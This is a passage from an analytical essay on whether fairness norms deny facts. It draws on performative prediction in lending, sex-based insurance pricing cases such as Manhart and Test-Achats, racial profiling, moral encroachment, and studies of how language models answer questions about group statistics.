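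The three remaining points are independent of this score, but they could still come from a school that expected less of C's children, employers who wouldn't train them, or banks that turned down their parents. Some of these decisions may also have rested on predictions. A trial that also changed the employers' policy might remove another point, which would then count as self-fulfilled with respect to the employers. Past discrimination may have caused the rest, and no trial can undo a decision from forty years ago. The division into two points and three is the one that matters to the police chief deciding whether to keep the score. A legislature that could also change schools and hiring would need a different division.

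### Only at the margins?

The lending example also tests the second position's claim that feedback changes the argument only slightly. Group A has a base rate of 50%, with false positive and false negative rates of 20%. Group B starts at a base rate of 32%. Suppose feedback causes 15 points of this 18-point gap, so B's base rate would be 47% without it. The scores are still 0.8 and 0.2, and they remain calibrated.

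| B's base rate | High scores per 1,000 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32% | 200 | 5.9% | 50.0% |
| 41% | 350 | 11.9% | 31.7% |
| 47% | 450 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| 50% | 500 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

When B's base rate is 47%, the conflict remains, as the second position predicts, but it is much smaller. To give B the same error rates as A, the lender would have to treat 16 more repayers and 16 more defaulters as high risk, compared with 96 more of each when the base rate is 32%. With equal error rates, 80% of the people labeled high risk in A would default, compared with 78% in B at a base rate of 47% and 65% at 32%. A critic could still say that the label was less accurate in B, but by two percentage points instead of fifteen.

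So "only at the margins" is true of the theorem but can be badly wrong about the people it applies to. The phrase would be fair if feedback accounted for one of the 18 points. A lender can't tell from the theorem whether feedback accounts for that little or much more.

A small gap in base rates can still produce a large conflict. Mayson describes another study, by Berk and colleagues, of an algorithm that forecast arrests for domestic violence within 21 months. The base rates were 11% for Black defendants and 6% for white defendants. When the researchers made a forecast of "no arrest" equally reliable for both groups, the algorithm missed 49% of the Black defendants whom police later arrested and 93% of the white ones. It wrongly flagged 24% of the Black defendants who had no new arrest and 2% of the white ones.

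A cutoff can produce differences of this size. Suppose half of one group has a 14% risk and the other half 8%, while half of another group has an 8% risk and the other half 4%. The base rates are again 11% and 6%. If a court flags everyone above 10%, it flags half of the first group and nobody in the second. The false positive rates are then 48% and zero, and the false negative rates are 36% and 100%. If feedback accounted for part of the five-point gap, removing it might lower the risk of the first group's riskier half from 14% to 11%, which would change no decisions. It might instead lower that risk to 9%, and the court would then flag nobody in either group.

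## If a group difference is genuine, does a fairness norm deny it?

Women live longer than men on average, and a pension fund's predictions don't plausibly cause this, so defenders of fairness norms can't reply that prediction created the difference. If these norms deny facts, we should expect them to deny this one.

A fairness norm could govern what the fund's staff believe, for instance by telling them not to assume that a particular woman will outlive a particular man. It could govern what information they use, by forbidding them to charge a woman more because of her sex. Or it could govern what the fund says, by stopping its website or chatbot from reporting that women live longer. Someone can accept one of these norms and reject the others, and the claim that fairness norms deny facts may be true of one and false of another.

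### A pension fund in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid retired men and women the same monthly pension. Because women would on average draw it for a few years longer, the Department required them to contribute 14.84% more from their pay than comparable men. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits employment discrimination.

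The Court did not question the statistic. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that both sides accepted it as "unquestionably true", and contrasted it with the myth that women have more car accidents. But Title VII protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. These women would take home less pay throughout their careers and get nothing extra in retirement.

Taken alone, that argument would count against every way of grouping risks, because every grouping has exceptions. Some smokers, for example, outlive most non-smokers. As Chief Justice Warren Burger objected in dissent, nobody can tell in advance which women will die early, so the Department had no individual facts to use instead.

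Stevens's better argument was that good risks pay for bad ones in any group scheme, and people rarely object when the fit subsidise the unfit. The Department itself charged men and women equally for death benefits, which are worth less to people who live longer, so by its own reasoning it was overcharging women for them. Legislators have to decide which subsidies to allow, and Congress had ruled out classification by sex, as it had by race. A white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite baby, but the Court thought that Title VII clearly did not let employers dock white workers' pay for that reason.

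Burger called it "irrational to assume Congress intended to outlaw use of the fact" that women live longer. Even he objected to a ban on using the fact, not to a denial of it. The majority also let employers consider the make-up of their workforce when estimating what a pension plan will cost. An employer with mostly female staff still needs the correct life expectancies, or its fund will run short.

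The Department had about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees. If they all earned the same, and each man paid 100 and each woman 114.84, equal contributions of 102.47 would raise the same total. Men would pay about 2.5% more and women about 11% less. The real transfer from men to women may have been smaller, because the plan also paid survivors' benefits, and men's widows tend to collect them for longer than women's widowers do.

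### Equal premiums in Europe

A European directive of 2004 required insurers to stop charging men and women different premiums, but let member states exempt types of insurance where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium did so for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the exemption. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats* (2011), the European Court of Justice struck down the provision allowing such exemptions, with effect from 21 December 2012.

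The Council of the European Union had argued that men and women present different risks, so treating them differently is consistent with equality. The Court replied that whether two situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the law. The purpose of this directive was to introduce equal premiums, so men and women were comparable under it. An exemption without a time limit worked against that purpose.

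When the Court called people with different risks "comparable", it was interpreting a choice that legislators had made, although the word can sound like a denial of the difference. The directive's preamble accepts that some risks vary between the sexes. The ruling is also narrower than it may look, because it depends on the legislators' choice. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the Court, thought the Council could in principle have left insurance out of the directive.

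Kokott (2010), in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, came closer to disputing the facts. She argued that sex merely stands in for habits and circumstances such as work, diet and smoking, and that the effects of behaviour on life expectancy can "no longer clearly be linked" with sex now that traditional roles have weakened. An insurer could reply that its tables still show a gap between the sexes, whatever explains it. Her other argument doesn't depend on what explains the gap. She wrote that even if the risk of skin cancer varied with skin colour, it would be wrong to set health premiums by colour, and that sex is likewise a trait people can't influence.

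After the Test Achats judgment, the European Commission issued its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011). According to Mondaq's *Guidelines on the practical impact of the Test Achats judgment*, insurers may still collect data on sex and use it to calculate premiums in aggregate, as long as individuals don't pay different prices because of their sex. *EU Gender Directive*, a summary of the same guidelines, adds that insurers may use the data to decide how much money to hold in reserve. So the law forbids insurers from using the statistic to charge individuals different prices, but lets them use it for other purposes.

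Some customers pay for the rule. Oxera's *Gender and insurance* (2011), a forecast by an economics consultancy from before the rule applied, estimated the average losses for a few products:

| Customer | Product | Forecast effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man aged 65 | Pension annuity (an income for life) | Income about 5% lower, or worse |
| Woman aged 40 | Life insurance | Premium about 30% higher, or more |
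| Woman aged 20 | Car insurance | Premium 11% higher, or more |

Women therefore lose in two of the three cases. Kokott expected higher premiums for one sex to go with lower premiums for the other, but this may not hold when people can choose not to buy. Suppose an annuity of €1,000 a year costs the insurer €14,000 for an average man and €16,000 for an average woman. If equal numbers of men and women buy it, the insurer breaks even at €15,000. If half the men then decide not to buy at that price, the break-even price rises to €15,333, which may drive away more men.

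In *Possible Market Implications of Unisex Insurance Pricing*, Schmeiser, Störmer and Wagner suggest that unisex pricing may shrink the market, especially for annuities and life insurance, which are voluntary. *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection* (2018) describes a related incentive in Germany, where private health insurers had set prices by sex but the public system never had. The ban made private cover more attractive to women and less attractive to men. Schmeiser et al. also warn that drivers, who must buy insurance, may take more risks under equal pricing. If so, the fairness rule would raise risks that the old prices had held down.

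### Profiling with accurate statistics

Many people who tolerate different insurance premiums for men and women object strongly to racial profiling. In a 2004 Gallup poll, 67% of Americans said that police may never treat race as a predictor of crime when deciding which motorists to stop. In *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*, Mogensen asks whether the objectors could be right even about "unalloyed" profiling, in which unprejudiced police use accurate statistics and acceptable tactics to enforce just laws, and succeed in reducing crime.

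Many people would think secret racial profiling wrong, even though it might not cause the stigma and resentment of the police that are often given as the objection to profiling. The objection can't simply be that people don't choose their race, either. People don't choose their age or sex, yet many accept higher car insurance premiums for young men, and few objected in 2002 when investigators profiled the unidentified Beltway sniper as white.

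Mogensen thinks it is always somewhat unfair to judge people by statistics about traits they were assigned rather than chose, but that other considerations can easily outweigh this. The unfairness becomes serious when an act belongs to a larger pattern of similar acts that together produce a very bad outcome. He draws on the philosopher Marilyn Frye, who compared oppression to a birdcage, in which no single wire would hold the bird. Black motorists are subject to a pattern of this kind, but the white men suspected of being the sniper weren't.

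This makes the seriousness of one traffic stop depend partly on what other people do, which an individual officer may find hard to accept. But it doesn't require the officer to believe that groups offend equally often. It doesn't require feedback either, because if landlords, employers and police all used accurate figures to turn away or stop the same people, the cumulative burden could be severe even if none of the figures changed as a result.

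### Moral stakes and belief

The insurance rulings don't resolve Gendler's dilemma, because she is concerned with what people believe as well as what they do. Philosophie.ch's *Don't rush to judgment!* outlines several views of the woman who took John Hope Franklin for an attendant at the Cosmos Club. On one view, she was right to believe it and wrong only to act on it. On another, the belief was rational but still morally wrong to hold. On a third, statistics never justify a belief about a particular person. On a fourth, known as moral encroachment, the moral stakes meant that she needed more evidence than she had.

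*Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* compares the idea to a practical case. Hannah remembers her bank being open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If she has no urgent business, that is enough for her to believe it will be open tomorrow. If she must deposit a cheque tomorrow to cover a bill, she should confirm that the bank will be open, even though her evidence is the same.

A simple model shows how this works. Let *L* be the cost of believing something false and *M* the cost of failing to believe something true. Believing is worth the risk when the probability is greater than

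*L* / (*L* + *M*).

The threshold is 90% if *L* is nine times *M*, and 99% if *L* is 99 times *M*. If 97% of the Black people at a club are staff, the belief that a given Black man there is staff passes the 90% threshold but not the 99% one.

Rima Basu argues that such beliefs call for more care because the evidence is a product of racism, and because being mistaken for staff does more harm in a place that used to exclude people like you. In her version of the story, members and staff wear the same formal clothes, so the man's suit doesn't show which he is. Renée Bolinger has a related view about acceptance rather than belief, where accepting something means being ready to take it for granted in one's reasoning and conduct.

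None of this requires anyone to dispute the 97% figure. The woman can know it, and think the man is very likely staff, without believing outright that he is. The evidence for a statistic about a whole population, such as the difference in life expectancy, is strong enough to meet any reasonable threshold for belief. But Sarah Moss applies moral encroachment to degrees of confidence as well. If a moral reason could make it wrong to be 97% confident when the evidence supports that confidence, the charge that fairness norms deny facts would be correct.

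Moss distinguishes "risky" beliefs, which do harm only if they are false, from "costly" ones, which do harm even if they are true. A norm that requires more evidence for risky beliefs protects people from errors, so it is hard to call that norm hostile to facts. A norm against costly beliefs would discourage true beliefs as well. Basu's examples seem to involve costly beliefs, whereas Moss looks for harms that come specifically from false profiling. One of these is a looping effect, in which someone wrongly taken for a criminal begins to act like one. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* objects that people often don't notice being profiled, so this harm may be too rare to raise the standard of evidence in general.

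Georgi Gardiner defends evidentialism, the view that only evidence determines what we should believe. She suggests that in cases like the coat check, the person has failed to consider the relevant possibility that the man is a member. That is an ordinary mistake in reasoning, and a norm against it would ask people only to think more carefully. Her explanation works well for the real incident, in which Franklin's suit should have made the woman think again. It is less convincing if someone has considered the possibility and correctly put its chance at 3%. It would then have to show why such a small chance matters here when people ignore small chances all the time. *Don't rush to judgment!* explains this by people's right to be judged on their own merits, which brings morality back into the explanation.

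Group statistics can also count in a group's favour. Black Americans are more likely than others to have their pain ignored and undertreated. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* argues that a doctor who knows this should need less evidence than usual to believe a Black patient who reports pain. In the model above, this means raising *M*, the harm of failing to believe. If *M* starts equal to *L* and triples, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%.

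An evidentialist can reach much of the same conclusion without appealing to moral stakes. If both groups report pain equally honestly and doctors believe one of them less often, doctors should believe that group more on the evidence alone. But on either view, doctors have to know the statistic about undertreatment, so a fairness norm can require someone to learn a fact about a group.

### Beliefs that sustain a gap

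A belief's role in keeping a group disadvantaged isn't evidence that the belief is false. In Coate and Loury's model of the labour market, employers' low opinion of one group is correct even though it sustains the gap. A law could change whom they hire without changing what they believe. So the belief's role in sustaining the gap is a reason against acting on it rather than against holding it.

This is harder to apply when people can't keep an expectation from affecting their behaviour. The biased managers in the French supermarkets probably never decided to interact less with minority cashiers. A school or company can deal with the problem by withholding information that teachers or managers don't need. Head office could keep the figures for planning, and nobody would have to disbelieve them. However, people who already know the figures may have to make a continual effort to keep that knowledge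 from affecting their behaviour, which is one of the burdens Gendler describes.

### When people use base rates too much

Gendler worries that people who ignore group base rates will judge less accurately. Cao, in *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgments via base rate intrusion*, reports experiments on the opposite error, with 5,138 participants in total. Participants used group differences even in tasks where both accuracy and fairness required setting them aside.

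Ignoring a base rate can sometimes be more accurate than relying on it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after seeing some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When the evidence about an individual is conclusive, the earlier odds no longer matter. Suppose that most surgeons in a country are men, and that a man and a woman have each just performed an operation that only surgeons perform. Both are certainly surgeons, so anyone who is less sure about the woman is mistaken.

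Cao found the bias in judgments involving gender, race, nationality and age, but people judged differently in comparable tasks that weren't about social groups. The experiments also showed ways to correct the bias. In cases like these, a norm against using group membership would make people more accurate. This doesn't apply to a case like the pension fund's, where nobody has conclusive evidence about how long an employee will live. But critics who count the accuracy lost under a fairness norm usually compare the norm with ideal use of the base rate, and people without the norm may fall well short of that.

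### What language models say about groups

The charge applies most directly to norms on statements, because a false statement about a group misstates a fact whatever the motive. In February 2024 Google suspended its Gemini image generator after it produced Black Vikings and Asian Nazis for users who hadn't asked for them. The incident led Huang, Yan and colleagues to test, in *FACT-OR-FAIR* (2025), whether models can be accurate about groups and still avoid stereotyping individuals.

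They collected 19 American statistics on subjects such as income, crime and life expectancy, and asked models which sex or racial group had the highest or lowest value. They also wrote scenarios about individuals. In one, a supermarket guard has to judge which of four people is least likely to have been involved in shoplifting, knowing only their names, ages, sexes and races. The fairness score is high if a model spreads its choices evenly across groups, or if its choices don't depend on whether it is asked for the highest or the lowest.

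| Model | Correct on sex | Correct on race | Fairness score in scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 40% | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 55% | 97 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 94% | 44% | 98 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 97% | 47% | 98 |
| WizardLM-2 | 97% | 44% | 98 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 91% | 53% | 98 |

The models' low scores on race could reflect a lack of knowledge rather than the suppression of uncomfortable facts. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions about race were harder because there are more racial categories and organisations define them differently. The four image generators they tested did much worse on facts. The best of them, DALL-E 3, scored 58% on sex and 30% on race, where guessing would give 50% and 25%.

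Huang and colleagues also prove that accuracy and evenness conflict. If a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly and there are *k* groups to choose from, the evenness of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, can be at most

−[*a* log *a* + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*.

With two groups, a model that is right 90% of the time can score at most 0.47 for evenness, and one that is always right scores zero. But this limit applies only if the same answers are supposed to be both accurate and even. Huang and colleagues want accurate answers to questions about statistics and even-handed answers in the scenarios, and the table shows that a model can do very well at both, at least for sex.

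Their explanation of the scenarios is less careful. They correctly say that a higher crime rate in a group doesn't mean that every individual in it is more likely to commit a crime. But if the guard knows nothing else about someone picked at random from the group, the group's rate is the best estimate for that person. When the researchers included the relevant statistic in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the racial group with the highest rate 50% of the time, twice as often as chance, which counted as bias in the test. The even-handed answer is defensible as a rule for guards, who shouldn't suspect people because of their race, but it would be false as a claim about probability.

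### Instructions to be unbiased

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence for the charge in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They reviewed 37 earlier tests of fairness in language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating groups identically. Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets, and the right answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions. Four sets are about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation, or when American law lets a synagogue prefer Jewish candidates. The other four are about values, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

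They score models on difference awareness and contextual awareness. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions where groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of 1,000 where they don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on popular older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on either of these measures. Across the ten models, more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

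The researchers then added instructions like those developers use to reduce bias, such as a request not to rely on stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in almost every case. It fell more on questions about values, but some models also reversed correct answers about facts. Once instructed to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

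In this experiment the charge is literally true. The model had given the right answer, and an instruction meant to promote fairness made it give a wrong one. A company that sold a chatbot with an undisclosed instruction of this kind would come close to what the FTC's proposed statement describes as deception.

But one of the instructions given to the model, that it was "NOT legal to take into account ANY protected characteristics", came from research on decisions such as who should get a loan or a job. Restricting the use of information in this way makes sense for a loan officer, but not for a question about how many women work in an occupation, because that question is about a protected characteristic. The error came from applying a decision-making norm to statements. Wang and colleagues want models to recognise group differences where they are real or relevant, and they suggest letting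 models look up facts in reliable sources.

Wang and colleagues tested models from 2024. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including the much newer GPT-5.6-Luna. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. So they had each model first decide whether the situation called for treating groups differently, and then answer. Of the five ways of prompting they compared, this one gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

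It didn't fully solve the problem. Some models took the same shortcut in the first step instead, and correcting that step didn't always improve the final answer. Still, the result suggests that much of the problem comes from how people ask the question, which is easier to fix than a lack of knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues used only the questions about values, because wrong answers about facts might reflect ignorance. One question asks whether there should be an effort to increase the share of college teachers who are Black Americans or white Americans, and the test counts "Black Americans" as the correct answer. Someone who opposes affirmative action would choose "neither" without getting any fact wrong. The study therefore doesn't show how often the newest models misstate statistics to seem fair.

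### What performativity changes

A norm that restricts only the use of a statistic does not deny a fact, whether or not the prediction helped to create the difference. But performativity affects how much the norm costs and for how long. Men in the Los Angeles plan would keep paying about 2.5% extra for as long as women outlived them. In the earlier lending example, banning the surcharge would remove the defaults it caused, so other borrowers would have nothing to subsidise.

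A norm on belief denies a fact only if it requires people to be less confident than their evidence warrants. Most versions of moral encroachment don't require this. Performativity doesn't excuse a norm that does, because the credit union in the earlier example will lose the money regardless of who caused the defaults.

A norm that makes a system state a falsehood about a disparity is also no better when the disparity is self-fulfilled. If women fill most jobs in some occupation because employers expect them to, a system that says neither sex is overrepresented there is still wrong. Feedback can justify a fuller answer, though. In *Manhart*, the Court remarked that people easily read separate life tables for men and women as showing innate differences, although men's heavier smoking may explain a significant part of the gap. A chatbot that gives the life expectancies and mentions smoking tells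 its users more than one that gives only the numbers.

When an apparent group difference comes from how the data were recorded, the shorter answer can be wrong. A chatbot that presented marijuana arrests by race as rates of drug use would misinform people, and a norm against that answer would make the chatbot more accurate.
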